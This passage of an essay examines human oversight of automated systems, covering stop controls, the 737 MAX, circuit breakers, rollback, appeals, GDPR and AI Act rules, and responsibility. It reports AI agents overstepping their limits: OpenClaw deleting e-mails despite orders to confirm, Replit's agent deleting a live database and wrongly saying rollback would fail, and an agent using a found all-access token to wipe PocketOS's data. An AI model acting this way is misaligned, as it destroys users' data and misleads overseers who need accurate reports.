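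Sometimes a person sees the problem but can't reach the control that stops it. In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director at Meta's AI lab, told an AI agent called OpenClaw to confirm before acting, but it began deleting her e-mails. She wrote in a post, reproduced by Willison (2026), that she couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer that hosted it. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* quotes her telling the agent that it stopped only when she killed all the processes on that machine. A chat message asking an agent to stop works only if the agent follows it, so the user also needs a way to shut down the program or cut off its access to the account.

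### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had switches that would stop its faulty flight-control software, but two crews still lost control. Boeing had fitted the plane with larger engines, which tended to push the nose up when it was already high. To counter this, Boeing added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which moved part of the tail to bring the nose down. NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the American accident investigators, explains how it worked when a pilot was flying by hand with the wing flaps retracted:

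1. One of two sensors measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, and the reading passes a limit.
2. MCAS moves the tail to push the nose down, for about ten seconds in the first accident.
3. The pilot presses a switch on the control wheel to stop or reverse the movement.
4. If the reading is still too high five seconds after the pilot releases the switch, MCAS pushes the nose down again.

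The switch on the control wheel therefore cancelled one MCAS command but did not prevent the next. To stop MCAS completely, the pilots had to use a separate pair of cut-out switches that disconnected the motor moving the tail.

On 29 October 2018, one sensor on Lion Air flight 610 read about 20 degrees higher than the other. The plane's automated MCAS system pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered nearly every push, but not all of the last few, and the plane crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

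The crew who had saved the same plane on its previous flight did not understand the problem immediately either. The captain turned the motor off with the cut-out switches, turned it back on, saw the problem return, and turned the motor off again. This was in effect a test that identified the motor as the problem, and the crew flew the rest of the way adjusting the tail by hand.

The faulty reading also caused several other warnings. The captain's control column shook, which normally means the plane is about to stall, and the two sides of the cockpit showed different speeds and altitudes. None of these warnings mentioned MCAS, and Boeing hadn't told pilots it existed.

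According to the NTSB, Boeing had given airlines information about MCAS by the time of the second crash, that of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 on 10 March 2019. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* adds that pilots received instructions but no formal training. One sensor on the plane read 59 degrees higher than the other, probably because a bird had broken it, and this crew did use the cut-out switches.

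But the tail was still pushing the nose down, and cutting off the motor had also disabled the electric switches for correcting this. The Independent reports that the manual method failed because the plane was flying too fast. The flight data suggest that the crew then turned the motor back on. They briefly used it to raise the nose, and five seconds later MCAS pushed the nose down again. All 157 people on board died.

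The Lion Air crew knew within seconds that something was wrong but apparently never identified the cause. The Ethiopian crew used the right pair of switches, but the plane was still in a dangerous state afterwards. The same switches had been enough on the flight before the Lion Air crash, when the crew used them while the plane was still manageable.

### What Boeing assumed about pilots

Boeing classified an unwanted MCAS activation as "major", two levels below "catastrophic", because it assumed that pilots would quickly recognise the movement of the tail, correct it, and follow the procedure for a runaway motor. Boeing tested this in a simulator by moving the tail as MCAS would. It did not simulate the sensor failure that could cause an unwanted activation, so the test pilots did not face a shaking control column or conflicting airspeed readings.

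The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how multiple alerts would affect pilots. American regulators' guidance had allowed Boeing to make its assumptions about pilots. Indonesian investigators, quoted in AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*, also found that these assumptions were consistent with industry guidelines but incorrect. Molloy's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019) reports that the investigators listed nine contributing factors.

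People still disagree about how much responsibility the pilots bear. In 2022 the NTSB said the Ethiopian crew could have recovered the plane by following the procedures that existed at the time. That may be right, but a safeguard will fail for some competent crews if it depends on them acting correctly within a short time, during several misleading warnings.

Boeing's redesign made the plane less dependent on the cut-out switches. According to Boeing, MCAS now works only when both sensors agree and activates only once in response to a faulty reading. The pilot can always overpower it by pulling on the control column.

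### When the machine should overrule the person

Giving people more power to override software would have made some accidents more likely. On 1 July 2002, a Russian airliner and a cargo plane collided over Überlingen, Germany, killing 71 people. Both planes had collision-avoidance systems, which coordinate their instructions so that one crew climbs and the other descends.

The Russian crew were already descending on a controller's orders when their system issued an instruction to climb. They kept descending, and the controller repeated the order to descend seven seconds later, as Learmount reports from the investigation. The cargo crew also descended, following their own system's instruction. MiGFlug's *Überlingen* quotes the German investigators' conclusion that the planes would not have collided if both crews had followed their systems' instructions.

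The rules at the time were unclear about whether the system or the controller had priority. Since November 2003, international rules have given priority to the system. A pilot who overrides it may be acting on a reasonable view of their own situation, but they also make the instruction given to the other plane dangerous.

Software may also need to act without any response from the pilot. American F-16 fighters have a system that pulls the plane up just before it would hit the ground. Popular Science describes two pilots who passed out over Nevada about six months apart and survived because of it. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, from the Air Force laboratory that developed the system (AFRL), credits it with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014.

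Defence Blog notes that the pilot can still override the system. Conflicts should be rare because the system waits until the last moment, by which time a pilot who is conscious and knows where the ground is will normally have pulled up. An unnecessary pull-up is usually much less harmful than a crash. MCAS, by contrast, acted repeatedly on one bad reading while alert pilots tried to stop it.

### Limits that work without a person

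A circuit breaker works automatically, so nobody has to notice a problem and decide what to do under pressure. If the American S&P 500 share index falls 7% below the previous day's close, the exchanges stop trading for 15 minutes. They stop again at 13%, and at 20% they close for the day. The 7% limit halted trading four times in March 2020. These pauses give people time to think, unlike the five-second pause in the 2010 crash.

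A badly chosen limit can make the problem worse. In January 2016 China introduced a 15-minute trading halt when shares fell 5% and closed the market for the day when they fell 7%. The two limits were only 2 percentage points apart, compared with 6 in the American system. After the first halt, investors had a strong reason to sell before the market closed for the day. It closed early on two of the first four trading days, and the regulator suspended the rule.

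Spending and rate limits can help restrain AI agents. An agent with a $100 limit on each purchase can still spend $50,000 by making 500 purchases, so it also needs a limit on total spending. The payment system should enforce that limit, because the agent may misread or ignore an instruction to stay within it. Even then, if the system updates the running total only once an hour, an agent making one $100 purchase a minute can exceed the limit by nearly $6,000.

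A rate limit gives people time to respond. If a company can tolerate losing 20 records, and someone takes ten minutes to stop the agent, the agent should be able to delete no more than two records a minute. A rate limit doesn't help if a single command can delete the entire database.

In a staged release, a company gives a new version to a few users first. If it starts with 1,000 people, a fault that affects one in 100 will appear in about ten cases, but one that affects one in 10,000 has about a 90% chance of not appearing at all. The first stage also has to last long enough for the harm to appear. If an agency tests a new repayment rule for only a week, it may expand the rule before any claimant has found the payslips needed to challenge a decision.

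In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers without first trying it on a small group of them. About 8.5 million Windows computers crashed. The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed computers couldn't download the fix, and staff had to repair them by hand. CrowdStrike then promised to release such updates in stages.

### Undoing a change and undoing its consequences

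In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing an AI coding agent from Replit when it deleted a live database, although he had told it not to change anything. Fortune (2025) reports that the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The agent told Lemkin that a rollback, which restores an earlier version, would not work. He tried it anyway and recovered the data.

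Lemkin could have lost the records by believing the agent, even though they were recoverable. A user should be able to see the available backups without asking the agent that caused the damage. Replit also responded by separating the development database from the live one, so the agent's routine work would not touch customers' data.

A 2026 case is better documented because the customer and the company hosting the database both described what happened. On 24 April an AI agent was working on a test system for PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. The agent ran into a login problem and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume, which turned out to hold the live database. Crane writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the deletion took nine seconds.

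The agent had found an access token (a password for software) in an unrelated file. Crane, the founder of PocketOS, had created the token to manage web addresses, but it gave access to everything in the account. The deletion also appeared to destroy the recent backups, which were in the same volume, and PocketOS had to restore a three-month-old copy.

The hosting company, Railway, already gave people who deleted a volume through its website 48 hours to undo the deletion, according to Abdelwahab in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. A program that sent the same request directly to Railway's servers deleted the volume immediately. Another customer had lost a database this way on 13 April, and a Railway employee replied that the deletion was permanent (*Postgress volume lost*).

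Railway eventually recovered PocketOS's database and extended the 48-hour delay to every deletion, but it could not undo what had happened in the meantime. On Saturday morning people arrived to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct the bookings from payments, calendars and e-mails, and expected the billing problems to take weeks to fix. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data.

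A company should compare how long recovery takes with how soon people will need the system. If customers arrive at 8 a.m. on Saturday, a perfect backup that takes until Monday to restore is too slow. The company should also practise restoring its backups, and keep at least one that the agent can't access.

Delayed deletion has its own problems. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, a Railway user, meirelon, saw a deleted volume still listed, assumed the command had failed, and kept repeating it. In *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected*, another user tried to open the data during the 48-hour delay but found it frozen. Recovering it required a link that Railway had emailed to the account's administrators. A delay works much better if the screen shows what will happen, when, and how to cancel it.

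### When stopping is dangerous

Turning a system off is safe only if nothing depends on its next action. In June 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors on Air France flight 447 as it crossed the Atlantic at night, and the autopilot switched itself off. The plane stalled and crashed, killing 228 people. French investigators, whose findings the NTSB summarises, concluded that the failure messages did not help the crew diagnose the problem quickly.

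It was reasonable for the autopilot to disconnect without reliable speed readings, but this left the crew to take over at a very difficult moment. A more gradual return of control might keep the plane level at a steady engine setting while the pilots work out what has failed. This is only possible when enough sensors still work for the software to do it safely.

A system's fallback can also do harm if it is based on wrong information about the situation. In October 2023 a car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi in San Francisco. The taxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Pulling over is a sensible response to many collisions, but the software hadn't detected that she was under the taxi.

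Designers therefore need to choose a safe state for each system in advance. For software that transfers money, this may mean completing or cancelling the whole transfer, so that money doesn't leave one account without reaching the other. A benefits agency would do better to continue existing payments and stop new deductions than to shut everything down, which would leave claimants without money for rent. Once the agency has fixed the fault, it could restart with a small share of the letters and have staff check those before sending the rest.

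### Appeals against decisions about people

A person who receives a wrong decision usually cannot stop it herself, so she has to appeal. The Michigan claimant would first need a notice that reached her. The agency could send it by post as well as online, and start the appeal period only when it has some evidence that she received it.

The notice also has to give reasons that she can check. It should show the two wage figures, the weeks they cover and the calculation, not just state that "our records show an overpayment". She can then see that the agency has misread her fortnightly pay.

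An agency should normally suspend a decision while it considers an appeal. If it starts taking a disputed debt from someone's wages, they may miss their rent even if they later win. Suspension may make a genuine debt harder to collect months later, and some people will appeal only to gain time. Deciding appeals quickly reduces both problems.

The reviewer needs the power to change the result and evidence that the original system lacked, such as payslips obtained directly from the employer.

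If an appeal reveals a faulty rule, the agency should find everyone the rule affected. If the rule produced 1,000 wrong debts and 100 people appeal successfully, correcting only those cases leaves 900 people with debts they don't owe. This happened on a much larger scale under Robodebt.

### How few people appeal

Some of the best figures on appeals come from Medicare Advantage, the private insurance plans that many older Americans choose instead of the government's Medicare coverage. These plans often require approval before treatment. According to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), insurers fully or partly refused 4.1 million requests for approval in 2024.

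The US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) examined nursing care more closely in *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (June 2026). A companion report covered two kinds of hospital care. Henry reports its results in *OIG reports blast prior authorization use in Medicare Advantage*, writing for the American Medical Association, which campaigns against these approval requirements.

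| Type of care | Denials appealed | Appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| All types, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7%, at least in part |
| Skilled nursing facilities, June 2024 | 18% | 95% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation, June 2024 | About a third* | 43% |
| Long-term acute care hospitals, June 2024 | About a third* | 36% |

*Combined figure for both types of hospital care.

Patients appealed 18% of skilled nursing denials and won 95% of those appeals, so roughly 83% of the denials stood. The contractor naviHealth handled half of the nursing requests, and when patients appealed its denials, insurers overturned 97% of them. Patients have sued naviHealth's parent company over a program that predicts how long someone will need care, though the company says the program doesn't make coverage decisions. The government's figures don't separate decisions that relied on software from those that didn't.

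A successful appeal can also come too late. *ICYMI*, from the nursing home industry group AHCA/NCAL, reports that patients who appealed waited six days on average, and 17% waited at least ten. The Medicare Rights Center says many stay in hospital during that time. Suspending a refusal does not by itself provide the care, so these patients need either a very fast appeal or temporary approval.

### Why successful appeals don't give the error rate

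The 80.7% figure does not measure the share of all 2024 denials that were wrong. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, especially if a doctor helps them. KFF also notes that some original requests may have lacked the necessary documents, in which case the insurer may have been right both to refuse at first and to approve later.

About 9% of all denials (11.5% × 80.7%) were successfully appealed. Based on the appeals alone, the share of denials that deserved to be overturned could be anywhere from 9%, if every unappealed denial was correct, to 98%, if every one was wrong.

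A random audit can narrow this range. HHS OIG's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* examined a sample of 250 denials from one week in June 2019 and estimated that 13% met Medicare's coverage rules. That year, patients appealed 7.5% of denials and more than 80% of the appeals succeeded, according to KFF. These figures are compatible, as an example with 1,000 denials shows:

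| | Wrong denials | Correct denials | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appealed | 60 | 15 | 75 |
| Not appealed | 70 | 855 | 925 |
| Total | 130 | 870 | 1,000 |

If the insurer decides every appeal correctly, 60 of the 75 appeals succeed (80%), although only 13% of the denials were wrong. More than half of the wrong denials still stand because nobody appealed them.

The real process may have caught fewer wrong denials. Advisory Board (2022) reports that insurers reversed about 3% of the denials in the audit. Even if all these reversals corrected mistakes, at least ten of every 13 wrong denials stood. An organisation that wants to know how often its system is wrong therefore has to audit cases that nobody appealed.

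A high success rate on appeal is still a good reason to investigate. After finding that patients won 95% of nursing appeals, the inspector general recommended that Medicare's managers fix whatever was going wrong in the first reviews. The managers did not clearly accept or reject the recommendation.

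## Legal duties of review and who answers for the outcome

Many organisations review automated decisions only because a law requires it. Such a law has to define what counts as human involvement, or an organisation could comply by having someone approve every decision without reviewing it. The law also affects who answers for a wrong decision, which could be the person who approved it, the manager who set the workload or the company that built the software.

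### The European rule on automated decisions

The main European rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. This would normally cover a loan refusal but not a film recommendation.

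The law calls this a right, but it works as a ban and applies even if nobody objects. An organisation may still fully automate a decision if it needs to do so for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. The person can then give their side, contest the result and ask for a human to step in. Review can therefore come after the decision in these cases, instead of before it as the ban otherwise requires.

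The regulation doesn't specify how much a human must do. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* (Levitina, 2024) summarises guidelines from European data protection authorities, under which a reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider other information as well as the machine's output. A caseworker who approves 300 letters in a morning would probably fail this test. But the guidelines set no minimum time for a review, and the person affected has no say in who the reviewer is.

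The word "solely" also gives organisations an incentive to add a reviewer. An organisation must tell people when a decision about them is fully automated and explain the logic involved, but if it adds a reviewer, it may argue that these duties no longer apply. A token reviewer can therefore leave someone with fewer rights than no reviewer would. Levitina warns that people might then never learn that software was involved, which makes it very hard to complain that the reviewer did nothing. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) use the title word for vague claims about a "human in the loop" that make a system look safer than it is.

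### When a score counts as the decision

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, closed part of this loophole in *OQ v Land Hessen* in December 2023. The case concerned a woman whose loan application failed after the lender received negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her. It gave her her score and a broad outline of the method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also said that the lenders made the decisions.

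The EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency, was too low. If the Court of Justice had ruled that only the lender made a decision, nobody would have had to explain the refusal properly, because the lender didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

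Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that the result depends on that finding about how banks behave. The same score could count as a decision if one bank follows it automatically, but only as advice if another investigates each applicant. The judgment gives no percentage at which advice becomes a decision. MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling* adds that the German court still had to establish whether the score had determined this particular refusal and whether one of the exceptions applied.

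The ruling probably matters outside banking too. If a contractor scores benefit claims for possible fraud and caseworkers nearly always follow the score, the contractor may be making decisions under Article 22, regardless of the terms of its contract.

### Symbolic review at Uber

Uber's software flagged some drivers for suspected fraud, and the company deactivated their accounts. According to WageIndicator's *March 2021*, Uber's formal procedure required two employees of its risk team to agree before a driver lost an account. Four drivers sued in Amsterdam, and the lower court accepted that people had made the decisions.

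The Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed in April 2023. Uber said that staff in Kraków had investigated each case by hand, but WageIndicator's *April 2023* reports that Uber could not show their work was "much more than a purely symbolic act". Nobody had spoken to the drivers. Uber also gave no examples of the team talking to a suspended driver before deciding whether to make the suspension permanent. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* notes that the court rejected trade secrecy as a reason to withhold information relevant to explaining the decisions.

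The ruling is useful because it made Uber prove that the review was real. The drivers could hardly have proved that it wasn't, because they had no way of knowing what happened in Kraków. Getting the information was still slow. WageIndicator's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply* (2023) describes a later ruling that Uber had not given two of the drivers the information the appeal court had ordered it to provide. The penalty had built up over 146 days at €4,000 a day.

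In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber about €825 million over automated driver suspensions between 2018 and 2022. Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) reports that the investigation followed complaints from 171 French drivers. Uber's system could suspend drivers for suspected fraud or low ratings, and persistently low ratings could lead to permanent deactivation. The regulator said a human should have reviewed these decisions first. Sterling, in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, calls the fine the second-largest yet under the GDPR. Uber considers it disproportionate, says its policies include human review, and plans to appeal.

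An automatic suspension can be reasonable while someone investigates, like the hold on a suspicious bank transfer. But a suspended driver loses income every day, so the case for suspending first is much weaker if the investigation takes weeks or never happens.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 22 regulates decisions about people, whereas the EU's AI Act of 2024 also regulates how companies build the systems. Article 14 requires the makers of "high-risk" systems, including many used in recruitment, credit scoring and public benefits, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to:

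- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system;
- stop the system in a safe state.

The maker has to provide a working override, and a separate article requires the organisation using the system to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Awareness of automation bias may not help much by itself, since explaining the bias to students in Skitka's experiment removed only about a third of the errors it caused.

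Article 14 has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely, for example by matching faces in a crowd against a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. But EU or national lawmakers can exempt police, border, migration and asylum authorities, which are among the main users of such systems, if they consider the rule disproportionate. The two people may also make the same mistake if they both rely on the same blurred image, so one of them should check other evidence, such as whether the suspect was in another city that day.

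None of this applies yet. The original date for these uses was 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed it a few days beforehand through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date as 2 December 2027. High-risk AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as machinery, has until 2 August 2028.

### Britain and the United States

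Britain kept Article 22 after leaving the EU but replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Since February 2026, organisations there have been able to automate most significant decisions without fitting one of the old exceptions, as long as they tell people about the decision and let them respond, ask for human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity.

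The United States has no general equivalent, but some states have rules for particular uses. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) cites a Washington State law on facial recognition by public agencies. A California law on health insurance took effect in 2025. The table compares how these laws describe the human role.

| Law | When a person must be involved | What makes the involvement count |
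|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Before a significant decision, unless an exception applies | Authority and competence to change it, and use of other information (from the guidelines) |
| UK, 2025 act | Usually afterwards, if the person asks | It must be "meaningful", taking into account how far profiling produced the decision |
| Washington State, facial recognition | In decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | Training, and authority to alter the decision |
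| California, health insurance | Before an insurer refuses care as medically unnecessary | A licensed and competent clinician considers the patient's history and circumstances |

The British change will save organisations a lot of routine checking, but its protection depends on people asking for review. Few may ask, judging by how rarely Medicare Advantage patients appeal. The act lets ministers further define meaningful human involvement, so the protection could become stronger or weaker without a new act.

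California's rule is the most specific about evidence. A doctor who spent 1.2 seconds on a denial, the average reported at Cigna, could not have considered the patient's medical history. Lawmakers can write such a precise rule much more easily for one kind of decision than for everything from loans to driver accounts.

### How a regulator can tell whether review is real

In its 2025 report, the EDPS recommends presuming that a decision is automated whenever staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations. The organisation should then provide the same oversight as if the system had acted by itself. This is advice on good practice, as the report does not interpret the law. The approach is similar to that of the SCHUFA ruling, in which the court looked at what lenders did with the score.

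An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish tool that estimates the risk of domestic violence, found that police followed its recommendations 95% of the time. This is a reason to investigate, but the tool may have been right in most of those cases. In 2020, England's exams regulator used an algorithm that gave about 40% of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The regulator's external advisory group had no power to change how it used the algorithm.

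The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (May 2026) turns this advice into points an organisation can check. The questions in the table paraphrase the checklist.

| Question | What the checklist looks for |
|---|---|
| Can the reviewer refuse? | A job description that mentions overrides, and power to halt the whole system without reprisal |
| Do they have time? | A maximum workload for each shift, with no other tasks during review |
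| Do they catch errors? | Planted errors, with the accuracy and speed of each response recorded |
| Can they judge a case alone? | Regular tests without the system's help |
| Does anyone check the reviewers? | A log of every override, and audits of a set share of decisions, such as 10% |
| What happens in serious cases? | Two people who decide independently, and a procedure for disagreements |
| What happens after a failure? | A search for the underlying cause instead of a scapegoat |

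The EDPS offers this checklist as a self-assessment for EU institutions and says it is not a test of legal compliance. An agency could truthfully tick the workload box by setting a maximum of 300 letters a morning, even if that was too many to review carefully. It would be much harder to inflate the share of planted errors that reviewers catch, as long as the errors were realistic. The checklist also says a system that needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm isn't ready for use.

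### Responsibility when nobody foresaw the error

Showing that a review was a sham doesn't settle who should answer for the harm. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that sometimes nobody can, because machines that learn create a "responsibility gap":

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, which includes being able to predict its behaviour.
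2. A machine that learns changes its own rules as it gains experience.
3. Its makers and operators can't always predict what it will do under the new rules.
4. For some of its actions, then, nobody has enough control to be responsible.

The argument's weak point is how much someone must be able to predict to be held responsible. The owner of an aggressive dog doesn't know whom it will bite, but can still keep it on a lead. A company that releases a learning system knows the system will make some mistakes, and can choose to test it, limit it or wait. The argument works better for errors that careful testing would not have revealed. It hardly applies to Robodebt, because people wrote the averaging rule and lawyers warned them about it.

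The law can decide who pays even when there is a moral gap. New EU product liability rules, which member states must have in place by 9 December 2026, treat software as a product. Someone injured by defective software won't have to prove that the maker was careless. But the rules don't cover purely financial harm, such as a wrongly refused loan. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025. Wilson and colleagues say that it would have excluded systems in which a human played a role, giving companies another reason to claim that a human was involved.

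The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls an operator a "moral crumple zone" if they take the blame for a failure they had little control over. This protects the reputation of the technology and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The person nearest the machine is easy to identify, whereas a design decision may involve dozens of people over several years.

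Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for "meaningful human control" in 2018. The phrase came from debates about autonomous weapons, but they meant it to apply to other systems too.

- *Tracking* means that the system responds to the reasons that matter to people and to the relevant facts. A system that demands repayment should respond to whether the claimant actually owes the money.
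- *Tracing* means that at least one person who designed or used the system understood what it could do, and recognised that others could rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

Neither condition requires a person to approve each action. Robodebt failed the tracking condition because it claimed debts that many people did not owe. It came closer to meeting the tracing condition, since several officials understood what averaging would do. A system can therefore be out of control in this sense even when it is fairly clear whom to blame. The conditions are hard to measure because people disagree about which reasons should matter and how much understanding is enough.

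### The death in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was behind the wheel. Her job was to watch the road and take over if the software made a mistake.

The NTSB found that the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was about 100 metres away. The software classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a bicycle, switching back and forth. Each time it changed the classification, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. Uber had not designed the software to expect pedestrians outside a crossing.

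The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before acting, because false alarms had been making the cars brake sharply. It sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before the impact, too late for anyone to respond. Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking so the two systems would not interfere with each other.

Vasquez had been looking down repeatedly and looked up about a second before the crash. Investigators found her phone had been streaming a television show. Her lawyers said she was only listening to it and was looking at work messages on another phone. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe.

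| Who | What they controlled | What happened to them |
|---|---|---|
| Vasquez | Watching the road, steering and braking | Pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation |
| Uber | The software, the one-second delay, the number of operators in each car and how it supervised them | Settled with relatives; a prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against the company in 2019 |
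| Arizona | The conditions for testing on public roads | No criminal charges |

Prosecutors had originally charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause of the crash, but also criticised Uber's assessment of the risks, its supervision of operators and its failure to deal with their complacency. A few months before the crash, Uber had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one. It filmed the operators but rarely checked the recordings.

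Elish's idea fits this case only partly. Vasquez had a working brake and several seconds to use it, so she had much more control than someone who merely signs a decision. But Uber had given her a task that people are known to do badly, with nobody beside her to notice when she stopped. It seems reasonable to hold her responsible for looking away and Uber responsible for making her attention almost the only safeguard, though the criminal case dealt only with her part.

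There was also no real responsibility gap. Someone at Uber chose the delay and the number of operators, and a pedestrian crossing in the wrong place was foreseeable. The car failed the tracking condition because its software did not respond properly to a person in the road. Tracing is harder to judge, because Vasquez knew she was supposed to watch but may not have known about the delay, and the engineers who knew about it may have assumed she was watching.

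### Do oversight rules make bad systems acceptable?

Green argues that many laws on human oversight make things worse. He examined 41 policy documents on government algorithms, including enacted laws and official guidance. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as the GDPR does. Others stress that officials may depart from the algorithm, or require that officials' involvement be "meaningful".

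Green argues that these policies, though meant to protect the public, end up protecting the agency and its supplier. Most research suggests that people can't reliably do the job the policies give them. As a result, a government can defend a faulty algorithm by pointing out that a human makes the final decision, and can blame that human when something goes wrong.

He proposes that agencies justify an algorithm before using it for high-stakes decisions. An agency would first explain in writing why the algorithm suits the decision, with evidence that it improves human decisions and that the planned oversight works. Adding human oversight would not justify an algorithm that violated basic rights or was untrustworthy. The agency would then publish its justification and could use the algorithm only after public review and approval.

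The proposal might well have stopped Robodebt, because comparing a few hundred averaged debts with people's payslips would have revealed the problem. Allegheny County's call screeners might have passed the same test, because there was evidence that they resisted wrong scores. The proposal therefore doesn't require everyone to agree on how good human oversight is in general.

It has some weaknesses, though. The agency would gather much of the evidence about its own system, and a software update could make that evidence out of date. Public approval also does little to protect unpopular groups, since voters may approve a harsh system for people suspected of welfare fraud. The EDPS report describes a proposal by Johann Laux that addresses the first weakness. It includes limited terms for overseers, published tests of their performance, and a right to challenge the oversight in court.

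### Deciding what the person is for

Green judges oversight mainly by whether it prevents bad decisions. Crootof, Kaminski and Price treat that as one of several purposes, and they want lawmakers to choose among them. The table shows how some of the roles they describe would apply to the repayment letter.

| Role | What the caseworker does | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting errors | Checks the payslips | Time, independent evidence and power to change the result |
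| Keeping the service going | Calculates benefits when the software fails | Regular practice |
| Justifying the decision | Explains the debt to the claimant | Knowledge of how the software reached it |
| Protecting dignity | Listens to the claimant | Time, and a real willingness to respond |
| Taking responsibility | Signs the letter | Authority that matches the blame |
| Slowing things down | Holds the letter for a day | Permission to delay |

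Some people involved in automated decisions connect the system to its users, while others mainly reassure the public by being there. One caseworker can fill several roles, but the roles can conflict. Someone who spends an hour listening to a claimant has less time to check other people's payslips. A law that requires only "human involvement" lets the organisation choose the cheapest role.

### The case for individual review

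Some arguments for review, including one about dignity, don't depend on humans making more accurate decisions. SCHUFA scores a person on the assumption that they will behave like others with comparable characteristics. This may be a good prediction, but it gives little information about what that person has done. Green cites the philosopher Reuben Binns, who argues that individual justice requires human judgment when a decision involves ethics and context.

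Human officials also judge people by the groups they belong to, sometimes with more prejudice than a well-tested program. Green cites the legal scholar Aziz Huq, who doubts that people should have a general right to a human decision. A claimant whose benefit depends on simple arithmetic may prefer an accurate machine to a sympathetic official who makes mistakes. The dignity argument is much stronger when officials have discretion or are accusing someone of dishonesty.

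People also need a way to contest a decision using facts that the system cannot record. The Amsterdam drivers never had a conversation where they could explain what the software had flagged as fraud. This supports a right to reach a person with the power to change the result, but not necessarily a review of every case in advance. Levitina argues that a human must settle the challenge, since another automated decision would raise the same problem.

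Finally, a named decision-maker can be required to explain the decision. Knowing this may make them more careful, and the claimant has someone to question. But if the caseworker can't refuse, naming them only creates a moral crumple zone, in which they take the blame for a decision they didn't control. The letter could also name a manager who can change the rule, so that complaints about it reach that person.

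### Records that make responsibility traceable

Deciding who was responsible requires knowing what each person knew and could have done. An organisation needs to record this from the start, because it is very hard to reconstruct later.

| What people may need to find out | Record to keep |
|---|---|
| What did the system decide, and why? | The input data, the output, and the version of the rule or model |
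| What did the reviewer know? | The evidence on the screen and the time spent on it |
| What did the reviewer decide? | The decision, the reasons and the reviewer's name |
| Could they have refused? | Their workload, their instructions and what happened after earlier overrides |
| Who accepted the risk? | Test results, internal warnings, and the name of the manager who approved the system |

The AI Act will require high-risk systems to log events automatically. For remote biometric identification, the log must identify the people who verified each match. Organisations that use high-risk systems must keep the logs for at least six months unless another law sets a different period. Six months is short for a benefits agency, since under Robodebt the agency could ask people about income from five years earlier. It would be fairer to keep the logs for as long as the agency can claim the debt.

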